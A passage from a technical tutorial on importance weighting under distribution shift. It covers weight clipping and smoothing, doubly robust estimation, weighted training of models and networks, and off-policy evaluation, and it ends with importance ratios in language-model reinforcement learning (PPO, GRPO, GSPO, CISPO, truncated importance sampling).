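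True density ratios average 1 over the source, so a k-hat above 1 cannot describe their true tail. Such a k-hat means that the sample is too small, or the estimated weights too poor, to show the far end of the tail. A low k-hat is weaker evidence, because a log of 20 equal weights has no tail to fit, and k-hat cannot detect conditions missing from the log.

### Clipping, powers and corrected weights

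When the weights are too uneven, the engineer can shrink the largest ones. This lowers the variance, but the weighted log represents a distribution between the source and the target.

Suppose we have 100 force readings, one from each of 100 conditions. Ninety-nine have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50.5, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 10,000/2,575, or 3.9. Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with that limit. Vehtari and colleagues describe a rule by Ionides that sets the limit at √n times the average weight, which here is 10. Clipping at this limit raises the ESS to 28, but the most heavily weighted reading's share of the total weight falls from 50.5% to 16.8%. If the true force is 3 newtons in that reading's condition and 1 newton in the others, the estimated mean force falls from the correct 2.01 newtons to 1.34.

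Whether clipping is worthwhile depends on how noisy the readings are. Over many random logs of 100 noiseless readings, clipping raises the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimate from 0.42 to 0.58. If each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 4 newtons, clipping lowers the error from 2.9 to 1.05.

Cortes and colleagues tried clipping the weights in their two-dimensional example, at the ratio of 0.75 where ordinary weighting worked. Performance did not change until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, and then it got worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are correct than when they come from estimation error. As an alternative, they sorted the weights into groups of similar size and replaced each weight with its group's average. Learning converged faster with these averages than with the original weights when they chose the number of groups by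 cross-validation.

Another alternative, Vehtari and colleagues' smoothing, replaces the largest weights with the values expected from the fitted Pareto distribution and caps them at the largest original weight. It causes less bias than clipping because the top weights keep different values instead of all being cut to one limit.

Raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1 makes the weights more even. A power of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a power of 0 makes them all equal. For two unit-variance normals whose means differ by m, the weights w(x)^λ are proportional to the correct weights for a target shifted by only λm. With m = 2 and λ = 0.5, the usable fraction rises from 1.8% to 37%, but the weighted average now estimates the value for a distribution centred halfway between the original distribution and the target.

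The best power depends on the noise, the size of the shift and the model's errors, none of which she knows exactly. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear model by weighted least squares at several powers, then combine the fits in proportions chosen from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. If the model is misspecified, then in the limit of large samples the combination does as well as the best possible weighted average of those fits. If the model is correct, a growing penalty moves the combination toward the unweighted fit. In simulations and on one real dataset, the method often beat rules that select a single power. The guarantees are for large samples, so the engineer cannot use them to predict how well the method would do with a short log.

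Metelli, Russo and Restelli correct the weights themselves in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (2025). They take a power mean of each weight and 1:

[(1 − α)w(x)^s + α]^(1/s)

α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction, and s sets its form. As s approaches 0, the formula becomes w(x)^(1 − α). When s = −1, it is the relative density ratio from the previous section.

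| Weights in the example of 100 readings | ESS | Share of the largest | Estimated force (correct: 2.01 newtons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.9 | 50.5% | 2.01 |
| Clipped at 10 | 28 | 16.8% | 1.34 |
| Power mean, α = 0.1, s = −1 | 37 | 14.0% | 1.28 |
| Square root (λ = 0.5) | 59 | 9.2% | 1.18 |
| All equal | 100 | 1.0% | 1.02 |

The ESS is highest where there is no correction at all, so the engineer should not choose a remedy by maximising it.

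Metelli and colleagues designed their correction for decisions that require high confidence. Their error bound for the plain estimator grows as 1/√δ, where δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. With suitable settings and enough samples, the bound for the corrected weights grows only as √(log(1/δ)). For δ = 0.001, these factors are about 32 and 2.6. The correction is also smooth, whereas clipping has a corner at the threshold that can hinder gradient-based learning. But the right α and s depend on δ and on the second moment of the weights, and the version that sets them from data requires a higher moment to be finite.

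No correction removes the dependence on the shift entirely. Metelli and colleagues prove that for any estimator there are cases with a finite second moment in which, with probability at least δ, the error is at least

(largest |f(x)|/√6) × √(E_s[w(x)²] log(1/δ)/n)

The proof uses two possible inputs, one of which is rare under the source distribution. If the log doesn't include the rare input, no estimator can determine whether f is positive or negative there.

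### Doubly robust estimation

The engineer can also reduce the variance by combining the weights with a model of the force. Let m̂(x) be the model's prediction and ŵ(x) the estimated weight. With n_t target inputs x_j and n_s source records (x_i, y_i), the doubly robust estimate is

(1/n_t) Σ_j m̂(x_j) + (1/n_s) Σ_i ŵ(x_i)[y_i − m̂(x_i)]

The first part averages the model's predictions over the target. The second uses the weighted source records to estimate how far those predictions are off. Suppose she fitted the model and the weights on separate data, and write f(x) for the true average force at x. The expected estimate is then

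E_t[m̂(x)] + E_s[ŵ(x)(f(x) − m̂(x))]

If the model is correct, f(x) − m̂(x) is zero everywhere, so the second term vanishes whatever the weights are. If the weights are correct, the second term equals E_t[f(x) − m̂(x)], which exactly cancels the model's error. One correct component is therefore enough to remove the bias. When both are wrong, the bias is

E_s[(ŵ(x) − w(x))(f(x) − m̂(x))]

Because the two errors multiply, the bias is small if both are small.

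In the landing example, suppose the model correctly predicts 1 newton for slow landings but predicts 2 instead of 3 for fast ones. Its average prediction over the target is 1.5 newtons. Fast landings make up a tenth of the log and have a true weight of 5, so the correction is 0.1 × 5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5, which raises the estimate to the correct value of 2. With the penalised uLSIF weight of 2.5, the correction is only 0.25 and the estimate is 1.75. The plain weighted average with the same uLSIF weights would be 1.2.

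The weights now multiply the model's errors instead of the full forces, so a good model lowers the variance. Even with a perfect model, noise of variance s² in the readings still contributes s² E_s[w(x)²]/n_s to the variance, so a few huge weights remain harmful. The engineer can clip the weights in the correction term, which adds less bias than before if the model is good. In the example of 100 readings, suppose the model is exact except that it predicts 2.5 newtons in the heavily weighted condition. Clipping at 10 then gives 1.81 newtons instead of 1.34.

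The correction cannot adjust the model's predictions where the log has no records. If the target includes landings at two metres per second and the log has none, the estimate uses the model's prediction for them, including any extrapolation error.

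## Deciding whether to weight the training loss

Besides correcting an average, the engineer can use importance weights to train a model, by multiplying each record's loss by its weight. This helps when the model is too simple to represent the true relation, but it wastes data when the model can represent it. In a neural network, weighting may have almost no lasting effect.

### The weighted line

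Ordinary training chooses the predictor f with the smallest average loss on the source data. Importance-weighted empirical risk minimisation chooses the one with the smallest weighted average

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

where ℓ is the loss, for example the squared error. For any fixed f, the importance sampling identity makes this average an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on the target.

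In the earlier example the inputs were uniform on [0, 1], the true relation was y = x², and the best line was x − 1/6. Suppose the target density is 2x on the same interval, so w(x) = 2x. The target averages of x, x² and x³ are 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The variance of x is 1/2 − 4/9 = 1/18, and its covariance with x² is 2/5 − 1/3 = 1/15. The weighted line therefore has a slope of 18/15 = 1.2 and an intercept of 1/2 − 0.8 = −0.3.

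Weighting lowers the mean squared error on the target from 1/180 for the old line to 1/300 for the new line, 1.2x − 0.3. It raises the error on the source from 1/180 to 1/100, because the new line fits better near x = 1 and worse near x = 0. Weighting hardly improves the extrapolation. At x = 2, outside the data, the true value is 4, while the old line predicts 1.83 and the new line predicts 2.1.

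### When the model is correct

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when weighting helps a parametric model, which has a fixed number of parameters. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable, which is the same as least squares when the noise is normally distributed. The unweighted estimate approaches the member of the model class that fits best under the source distribution, while the weighted estimate approaches the one that fits best under the target distribution. These can differ if the model is misspecified, as x − 1/6 and 1.2x − 0.3 do. If the model is correct, both estimates approach the truth, and the unweighted one has the smaller variance in large samples.

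Tian (2024) proves in *Lecture 3* that a correct model has the same best parameter under both distributions. At any input x, the expected log-likelihood of the true parameter exceeds that of any other by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The true parameter is therefore best at every x, and so under any weighting of the inputs.

The cost of unnecessary weights can be large. Suppose y = βx plus noise of variance s², the source inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target inputs have mean m and the same variance. In large samples, the noise gives the unweighted fit a mean squared error on the target of (1 + m²)s²/n. For the weighted fit it is

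exp(m²) × (1 + 4m²)/(1 + m²) × s²/n

When m = 1, these are 2s²/n for the unweighted fit and 6.8s²/n for the weighted fit. When m = 2, they are 5s²/n and 186s²/n, so the weighted fit needs 37 times as much data to be as accurate.

Most engineers do not know whether their model is correct, and the choice to weight also depends on the sample size. The table below uses the earlier example of y = x² and the target density 2x, with noise of variance 1 in each reading. It includes a compromise that raises each weight to the power 1/2. The errors are mean squared errors on the target, calculated from large-sample formulas.

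| Fit | Error with unlimited data | Added by noise | 50 readings | 300 readings | 3,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, no weights | 0.0056 | 2/n | 0.0456 | 0.0122 | 0.0062 |
| Line, square-root weights | 0.0038 | 2.13/n | 0.0464 | 0.0109 | 0.0045 |
| Line, full weights | 0.0033 | 2.4/n | 0.0513 | 0.0113 | 0.0041 |
| Quadratic, no weights | 0 | 3/n | 0.0600 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |
| Quadratic, full weights | 0 | 3.43/n | 0.0686 | 0.0114 | 0.0011 |

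With 50 readings, noise matters more than the shape of the model, and the unweighted line is best. Among the lines, square-root weights do best with 300 readings and full weights with 3,000. With 3,000 readings, however, the unweighted quadratic has about a quarter of the error of the best line. An engineer who can see that her model is too simple often gains more by improving the model than by weighting the loss.

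She can also use the weights to test the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that a correct linear model has the same best coefficients whatever power the weights are raised to. If covariate shift holds and the weighted and unweighted fits differ by more than noise can explain, the model is probably wrong, though the test works only where there are data. In the example, the slopes differ by 0.2, and with a noise variance of 1 she needs about 720 readings for that difference to reach two standard errors.

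### How far the result extends

Shimodaira compared only weighted and unweighted likelihood estimators, in the limit of large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that with a correct parametric model and a large enough finite sample, no method of any kind beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Its excess loss on the target is, up to constants and a logarithm,

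Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n

The Fisher information matrix I_S describes how precisely source data determine the parameters, and I_T describes how strongly the target loss depends on them. For least squares, the trace is n times the average leverage of the target inputs. This is the 2 in the first row of the table.

The theorem holds even when the weights have no upper limit. In the drone's windy month, the target's variance was 2.25 times the source's, and the weights had infinite variance. Yet for a correct linear model with inputs centred on zero, the trace is only 2.25 times its value without shift. The increase is this small because the engineer has assumed that the line continues into speeds that the log rarely or never contains.

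Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so expressive that they are approximately correct. But their proof assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that the Fisher information matrix is invertible. Neural networks generally violate the first assumption, since swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the function. Ge and colleagues relax this assumption for one model whose two solutions differ only in sign, and leave the general case to future work.

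For misspecified models, weighted maximum likelihood has a proven error bound that requires the weights to have an upper limit. It has also been shown to be the best possible method in at least one specially constructed case.

Kernel ridge regression is closer to what an engineer might use for an unknown force. It searches a large space of functions for the one that minimises the average squared error plus λ‖f‖², where the norm ‖f‖ is large for rough functions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assume that the true function f* lies in this space and that no weight exceeds B. They prove that, with high probability, the unweighted estimate has a mean squared error on the target of at most

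4λB‖f*‖² + 80σ²B (log n / n) Σ_j μ_j/(μ_j + λB)

where σ² measures the noise and the numbers μ_j describe how rich the function space is. The first term is squared bias and the second is variance. With the best λ, the error shrinks as fast as any method can guarantee, apart from a logarithmic factor. The user needs to know B but not the individual weights.

The best λ falls as B grows, so a penalty tuned only for the source distribution will tend to smooth too much for the target. Without a shift, one can replace the penalty with a limit on ‖f‖, set to the norm of the true function, and minimise the plain training error. Ma and colleagues also found that under covariate shift, this can be strictly worse than the penalised version.

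If the weights are unbounded but have a finite second moment, Ma and colleagues recommend truncating them and prove that this gives the best possible rate, again up to logarithms. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends both results to other losses, including those for classification and quantile estimation. It truncates the weights at √(n E_s[w(x)²]), which changes few of them. For 10,000 readings, and source and target normals with unit variance whose means differ by 2, the limit is 739, and fewer than one source reading in 100,000 has a weight that large.

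Feng and colleagues' bounds can overstate the penalty for leaving the weights out in this case, because their bound for the unweighted fit is only an upper limit on its error. For a function space with a finite number of dimensions, and ignoring logarithms, their bound on the squared error shrinks as 1/n with truncated weights but only as n^(−1/3) without weights. Halving the bound takes twice as much data with truncated weights and eight times as much without weights. A correct linear model has a function space of this kind, yet Ge and colleagues' theorem gives its unweighted fit an error proportional to 1/n.

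All these kernel results assume that the function space contains the true function, but a space of smooth functions cannot contain, for example, a force that jumps at touchdown. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* They prove that kernel ridge regression then approaches the closest function in the space, where "closest" depends on the weights. Without weights, it is the closest on average over the source. Shimodaira's conclusion therefore holds for flexible models too, but weighting helps less as the model becomes more flexible, because the closest functions under source and target both approach the true function.

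A more flexible model does not help in the same way under label shift. In the coughing example, the probability of pneumonia given a cough rose from 0.8% to about 30%. A perfectly flexible model trained on the old data would still predict 0.8%. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Covariate and Target Shifts* (Gogolashvili, 2023) proves that a larger function space can remove the bias under covariate shift but not under label shift. A hospital in this position needs to correct for the new class frequencies however good its model is.

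### The dispute over deep networks

Many neural networks can fit every training example, so they don't have to trade errors on some examples against errors on others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what weights do in such networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, and repeated the training with 17 ratios of class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. After each pass through the training data, or epoch, they recorded the fraction of test images that the network classified as dogs.

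The weights changed this fraction a great deal early in training but had no clear effect on it after 1,000 epochs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. This comparison slightly overstates the weighted models' agreement, because each was a majority vote of nine networks, and majority votes vary less than single networks. Even so, it gives little evidence that the weights affected the predicted labels.

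The weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels. They ran this test because the earlier result could have been due to the task itself, since a picture of a cat shows a cat whatever the class frequencies are. With flipped labels, no classifier could be right every time, but the network still fitted all its training labels.

The same pattern appeared in BERT, a language model, when it was fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. People usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four epochs, so the experiment is not evidence that weights have no effect in an ordinary fine-tuning run.

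A classifier with two training examples shows why the effect fades. Put a positive example with a weight of 256 at x = 1 and a negative one with a weight of 1 at x = −1. The classifier computes ax + b and predicts "positive" when the result is above zero. The margins, which measure how far each score lies on the correct side of zero, are a + b and a − b. For the exponential loss, which resembles the usual cross-entropy loss at large margins, the total is

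256 exp(−(a + b)) + exp(−(a − b))

For any a, this is lowest when b = ½ log 256 = 2.77, which puts the boundary at x = −2.77/a. The boundary is at −0.69 when a = 4, −0.28 when a = 10, and −0.03 when a = 100. Training can always lower the loss by increasing a, so the boundary keeps moving toward 0, where it would be with equal weights.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the general result for linear classifiers. If a line or plane can separate the classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest gap, and the weights affect only how quickly it gets there. Giving an example a weight of 256 is equivalent to including 256 copies of it, and copies in the same place do not change the gap. Their bound on the distance from this final boundary shrinks only as 1/log t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to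 a million halves it. This is consistent with the long training that Byrd and Lipton needed. If no line or plane can separate the classes, the weights still affect the solution.

Weighting the loss can also fail to change what a regression network learns, for a simpler reason. If the network fits every recorded force exactly, its squared loss is zero however the examples are weighted, so changing those weights cannot make another fit better. An engineer with noisy readings would normally prevent an exact fit by stopping training early or adding a regularisation penalty.

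### Ways to make the weights count

Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. In the two-example classifier, a penalty that held a at 4 would keep the boundary near −0.69, and a weaker one that allowed a = 10 would leave it near −0.28. This difference illustrates their objection to the remedy, which is that the weights' influence then depends on the strength of a penalty unrelated to the density ratio. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but does not limit the parameters, did not restore the weights' effect. Batch normalisation preserved some of it, but they could not establish why.

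Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, instead blame the loss function's exponential tail, and replace it with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/margin. The two-example loss at large margins becomes 256/(a + b) + 1/(a − b). Doubling a and b now halves both terms, so the weights keep their relative influence as the parameters grow. Gradient descent converges to a boundary at −0.73, where the first margin is 6.3 times the second.

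The figure of 6.3 is the cube root of 256. For a related reason, the weights that work best with this loss may be much larger than the true ratios. Wang and colleagues analysed a linear classifier trained on τ times as many majority examples as minority ones and tested on equal numbers. They proved that its error is low when each minority example has a weight of about τ³, which for τ = 10 is 1,000 instead of the true ratio of 10. In the same setting, the widest-gap classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe enough. With weights of τ³, the training loss no longer estimates the target loss, so the user has to choose the power by testing.

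They then trained networks past the point of fitting every example, on imbalanced cats and dogs and on photographs of faces. With weights, the new loss beat cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Stopping training early improved results with both losses. But on the cats and dogs, a rival loss designed for imbalanced classes did 2% better than the new loss once they had tuned the rival more thoroughly. Discarding majority-class examples until the classes were equal was also a strong baseline, and Byrd and Lipton had also found that removing examples changed a network's predictions when weighting did not.

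Recent evidence does not show a large general benefit from weighting the training loss. In the 2026 experiments by Jiao and colleagues described earlier, the weights helped only slightly on photographs, and the method often did worse than ordinary training when it started from a pretrained network. The pretrained network may already have been close to correct on the target, but the experiments do not isolate the cause. Wang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so their results do not show whether a different loss would help a fine-tuned language model.

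### Choosing settings with weighted cross-validation

Whichever model the engineer uses, she has to choose settings such as the penalty, the exponent on the weights or when to stop training. Ordinary cross-validation estimates the error on the source, so it can select settings that do worse on the target. In the example with x², it gives an error, excluding noise, of 0.0056 for the unweighted line and 0.0100 for the weighted line, so it selects the unweighted line, which is worse on the target.

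Importance-weighted cross-validation corrects this. On each held-out part of the source data, she computes

(1/m) Σ w(x_i) ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

where m is the number of held-out records and f is the model trained without them. With the true weights, each result is an unbiased estimate of the target error of that particular model. The only bias comes from training on slightly less data than the final model will have. The two lines now score 0.0056 and 0.0033, in the correct order.

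Even if she trained without weights, or with the weights raised to a power, she needs the full weights on the held-out records because the aim is still to estimate the error on the target. The method therefore also suits a flexible model trained without weights, whose best penalty depends on the shift. It is also one way to choose a stopping time, a question Byrd and Lipton raised. Wang and colleagues chose their stopping time by accuracy on weighted validation data.

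Small differences between settings are hard to detect by validation. With noise of variance 1, full weighting improves the line's expected error from about 180 readings onward, but the gap of 0.0022 between the two lines reaches two standard errors only after about 7,700 readings. Uneven weights make the comparison noisier. If she uses the same estimated weights for training and validation, validation can't reveal errors in them.

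The table summarizes these considerations for covariate shift. In it, an effective sample size (ESS) is low if it is not much larger than the number of parameters to fit.

| Model fit | Overlap | ESS | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Part of the target missing | Any | Collect data there, or justify an assumption that bounds the error |
| Correct, few parameters | Adequate | Any | Train without weights |
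| Flexible, probably close to the truth | Adequate, weights bounded | Any | Train without weights and tune the penalty with weighted validation |
| Flexible, probably close to the truth | Adequate, a few very large weights | Any | Compare truncated weights with none |
| Too simple | Adequate | High | Improve the model if possible, otherwise use full weights |
| Too simple | Adequate | Low | Try truncated weights or a power below 1, and keep the unweighted fit as a baseline |
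| Network that separates its training data | Adequate | High | Use weights only with a penalty, early stopping or a slower-tailed loss, and compare with removing examples |

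## Learning a policy from data gathered by another policy

So far each record has been one input with one output. A robot makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the robot's state at the next. To predict from old flights how well a new way of flying would perform, the engineer has to weight whole sequences of decisions. The weight is easy to calculate, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

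### The weight of a trajectory

Suppose the drone decides ten times a second whether to brake gently or hard. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in state s, here the drone's height and speed. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one landing. Each step t earns a reward r_t, such as for staying near the planned path, and the return G(τ) is the sum of these rewards. The behaviour policy b flew the logged landings, and the engineer wants to know the average return of the target policy π.

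Under the behaviour policy, the probability of a trajectory is

p_b(τ) = p(s_1) Π_t b(a_t|s_t) P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)

where P describes how the drone's state responds to an action. For the target policy, the formula has π in place of b, but the starting conditions and the physics are the same. They cancel in the ratio:

w(τ) = p_π(τ)/p_b(τ) = Π_t π(a_t|s_t)/b(a_t|s_t)

The engineer could not have written down P, because it includes the unknown force of the air, but she does not need it. The average of w(τ)G(τ) over the logged landings is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return. She does need the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. Overlap now means that, in each state, the old policy gave a positive probability to every action the new policy might take.

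She can reduce the variance by noticing that a reward depends only on the actions before it. In any state, the next ratio averages

Σ_a b(a|s) × π(a|s)/b(a|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) = 1

so multiplying a reward by the ratios of later actions adds noise without changing the expected value. The per-decision estimate therefore weights each r_t only by the ratios up to step t:

(1/n) Σ_i Σ_t [Π_{k≤t} π(a_k|s_k)/b(a_k|s_k)] r_t

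where the states, actions and rewards are those of landing i.

### How the variance grows with the horizon

Suppose the old policy brakes gently or hard with probability 0.5 each, and the new policy brakes gently with probability 0.6 and hard with probability 0.4. The importance ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, so the second moment of the ratio for one decision is 0.5 × 1.44 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 1.04. For the product of the ratios over T decisions, it is 1.04^T.

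| Decisions | Second moment of the weight | Median weight in the log | Landings needed by the KL threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 560 million |

The last column uses Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold of about exp(L) samples, where L is the KL divergence. 100 decisions require a manageable number of samples, but 1,000 require far more than anyone could collect. The weights still have an expected value of 1, but nearly every logged landing has a weight close to zero, so the plain estimate will almost certainly be close to zero too.

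Per-decision weights reduce the variance of the estimate, but only to a limited extent. With a reward of 1 at each of 100 steps, the true return is 100, and the variance of the estimate from one landing is about 495,000 with trajectory weights and 50,000 with per-decision weights. If the only reward comes at the end, the two estimates are identical.

### Ways around the horizon

The engineer can replace the long product with a ratio of state visitation. Let d_b(s) and d_π(s) be the shares of time that the two policies spend in state s over a long run. The new policy's average reward per step is then the average over logged steps of

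[d_π(s)/d_b(s)] × [π(a|s)/b(a|s)] × r

This contains only one action ratio, no matter how long the flight is. If the drone's next state depended only on its last action, the state ratios would also be 1.2 and 0.8, and the second moment would be 1.04², or about 1.08, at any horizon.

She has to estimate the state ratio, and can do so without knowing the physics. The time a policy spends in a state must match the rate at which it arrives there:

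d_π(s′) = Σ_{s,a} d_π(s) π(a|s) P(s′|s, a)

If we write d_π(s), the state distribution under the target policy, as an unknown ratio times d_b(s), the distribution under the policy that gathered the data, both sides of the balance equation for d_π(s) become averages over logged transitions. We can then search for a ratio that makes the two sides equal. This introduces a new source of bias, because the state must include everything that affects the next state. An unrecorded wind, for example, would make the ratio wrong. The trajectory weight avoids this bias, provided both policies choose actions using only what the log records.

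The engineer can also change the policy a little at a time. If the new policy brakes gently with probability 0.51 instead of 0.6, the second moment after 1,000 decisions is only 1.5. She could reach 0.6 in ten such steps, collecting new flight data after each. When the change is small enough, the two policies also visit nearly the same states, so she can weight each action by its own ratio and ignore the other ratios with only a small error.

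Before a new policy flies, she may want a lower bound on its return and not just an estimate. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds M. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

weighted average − M √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

She would approve the new policy only if this bound exceeded the old policy's return. For ten decisions, M is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and 1,000 landings give a margin of 0.24 at 95% confidence. For 100 decisions, M is about 83 million, so the bound is useless.

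Capping the weights makes the test usable again. Because returns are never negative, a cap can only lower the expected estimate, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true average. With a cap of 20 and 10,000 landings, the margin is again 0.24. The cap also reduces the average weight from 1 to about 0.81, so the test will reject some policies that are in fact better. As with a choice among predictors, testing several policies on the same log widens the margin, because she has to divide δ by the number of policies.

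### Why language models train on off-policy data

Reinforcement learning of language models now routinely uses importance ratios. The model generates several responses to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the tokens (words or word fragments) of the better responses more likely. The policy is the model's distribution over the next token. The state, called the prefix, is the prompt plus all the tokens so far.

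Two of the remedies above, per-decision weights and visitation ratios, do little for language models. The reward usually arrives at the end of the response, so its per-decision weight is still the product of the ratios of all the tokens. Visitation ratios don't avoid this product either, because a long prefix almost never occurs twice and its visitation ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. Developers therefore keep policy changes small and tolerate some bias.

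Developers could avoid importance ratios if the current model generated every response it learned from. In practice, three things prevent this, one of which is the reuse of batches. Generation is slow, so developers make several updates from each batch, and after the first update the responses come from an older policy. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation takes about 70% of training time for a 32-billion-parameter model. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch for the model in *MiniMax-M1* (2025).

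Asynchronous generation also produces data from a different policy, because one set of machines keeps writing responses with old weights while another trains. *Rollout Correction*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library verl, lists this lag alongside replayed old data and differences in software.

The software differences are the least obvious cause. Developers generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the two programs can assign very different probabilities to the same token, even with the same weights. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. *MiniMax-M1* describes a case where this mismatch stopped the reward from growing. The engineers traced the mismatch to the output layer and computed that layer at higher precision, which raised the correlation between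 the two sets of probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated the last two causes by computing a third probability using the old weights and the training software. When they generated responses with low-precision (quantised) numbers, the software error stayed near 0.02 nats per token for the whole run. Over a long response, these errors added up to 8.9 nats, a factor of about 7,300 in probability. The error from old weights started near zero and grew with every update.

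### From PPO to ratios over whole responses

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), from 2015, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, put the idea of small policy changes into practice. Both weight each action by

r_t = π_new(a_t|s_t)/π_old(a_t|s_t)

and multiply it by the advantage A_t, which measures how much better the action was than the policy's average. TRPO also limits the KL divergence between the policies. PPO replaces that limit with a clip, and maximises the average of

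min(r_t A_t, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)

In PPO with ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio rises above 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. The weight clipping described earlier reduces a record's influence without removing it. PPO does not clip high ratios when the advantage is negative, so such a token with a ratio of 5 keeps its full weight of 5.

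Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common variant for language models, computes each response's advantage by comparing its reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. If two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58.

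Both methods weight each token only by its own ratio. As *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) points out, this leaves the gradient biased, because it does not correct for the different prefixes the new policy would generate. The full correction multiplies the ratios of all tokens in the response, but the variance of this product is usually far too large. Limiting each token's ratio does not solve this problem. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) shows that if no token's ratio exceeds exp(a/√T), the product over T tokens can still reach exp(a√T). For a = 1 and 10,000 tokens, each ratio can be above 1 by at most about 1%, but the product can reach about 10⁴³.

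Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, published in 2025, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s = [π_new(y|x)/π_old(y|x)]^(1/|y|)

where x is the prompt and |y| the number of tokens in the response y. It then clips whole responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the rationale that a reward for a whole response calls for a ratio over the whole response. But if each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the true ratio is about 21,000 and s is 1.01. GSPO in effect raises the weight to the power 1/1,000, so s corrects very little of the shift.

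Qwen tested GSPO on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. A small update can change which subnetworks a token uses, and this makes the token's importance ratio jump. GRPO needed a workaround that replayed the old subnetwork choices. GSPO reached higher rewards and benchmark scores than GRPO for the same computation without this workaround, even though it clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens.

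Clipping may explain this success better than importance weighting does. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO-style training on a similar model with and without the importance weights, keeping the clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped.

MiniMax found that clipping suppressed words such as "However" and "Wait", at which a model reconsiders its reasoning. These words were rare in its base model. Their ratios rose quickly after the first update, and the clip then excluded them from the other updates on that batch. MiniMax's method, CISPO, caps the ratio but keeps every token in the gradient. The cap underweights tokens whose probability has risen most, and *MiniMax-M1* acknowledges a slight bias. In a single comparison run by MiniMax itself, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, CISPO matched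 DAPO, a GRPO variant with a looser upper clip, in half the training steps.

### Correcting for the software mismatch

For the gap between the two programs, Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling (TIS). It multiplies each token's term in the update by

min(π_train/π_infer, C)

where π_train and π_infer are the probabilities from the training and generating software. In their 2026 lecture, Yao and colleagues compared it with several alternatives on a small model and school mathematics problems, and only TIS worked consistently. Without the cap, the ratio could become large enough to crash training. Putting the generator's probabilities directly into PPO's ratio could clip tokens before the model had changed at all. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model where the two programs nearly agreed, TIS did not always help, but it did no harm.

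*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) objects that a fixed cap treats high-probability and low-probability tokens differently. Suppose the training software gives a token five times the odds that the generator does. If the training probability is 0.1, the ratio is 4.6, but if it is 0.99, the ratio is only 1.04. A cap of 2 cuts the first ratio by more than half and leaves the second unchanged, although the disagreement in odds is the same. The paper's method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), uses the cap 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the training probability. This reduces the two ratios to 3.07 and 1.02.

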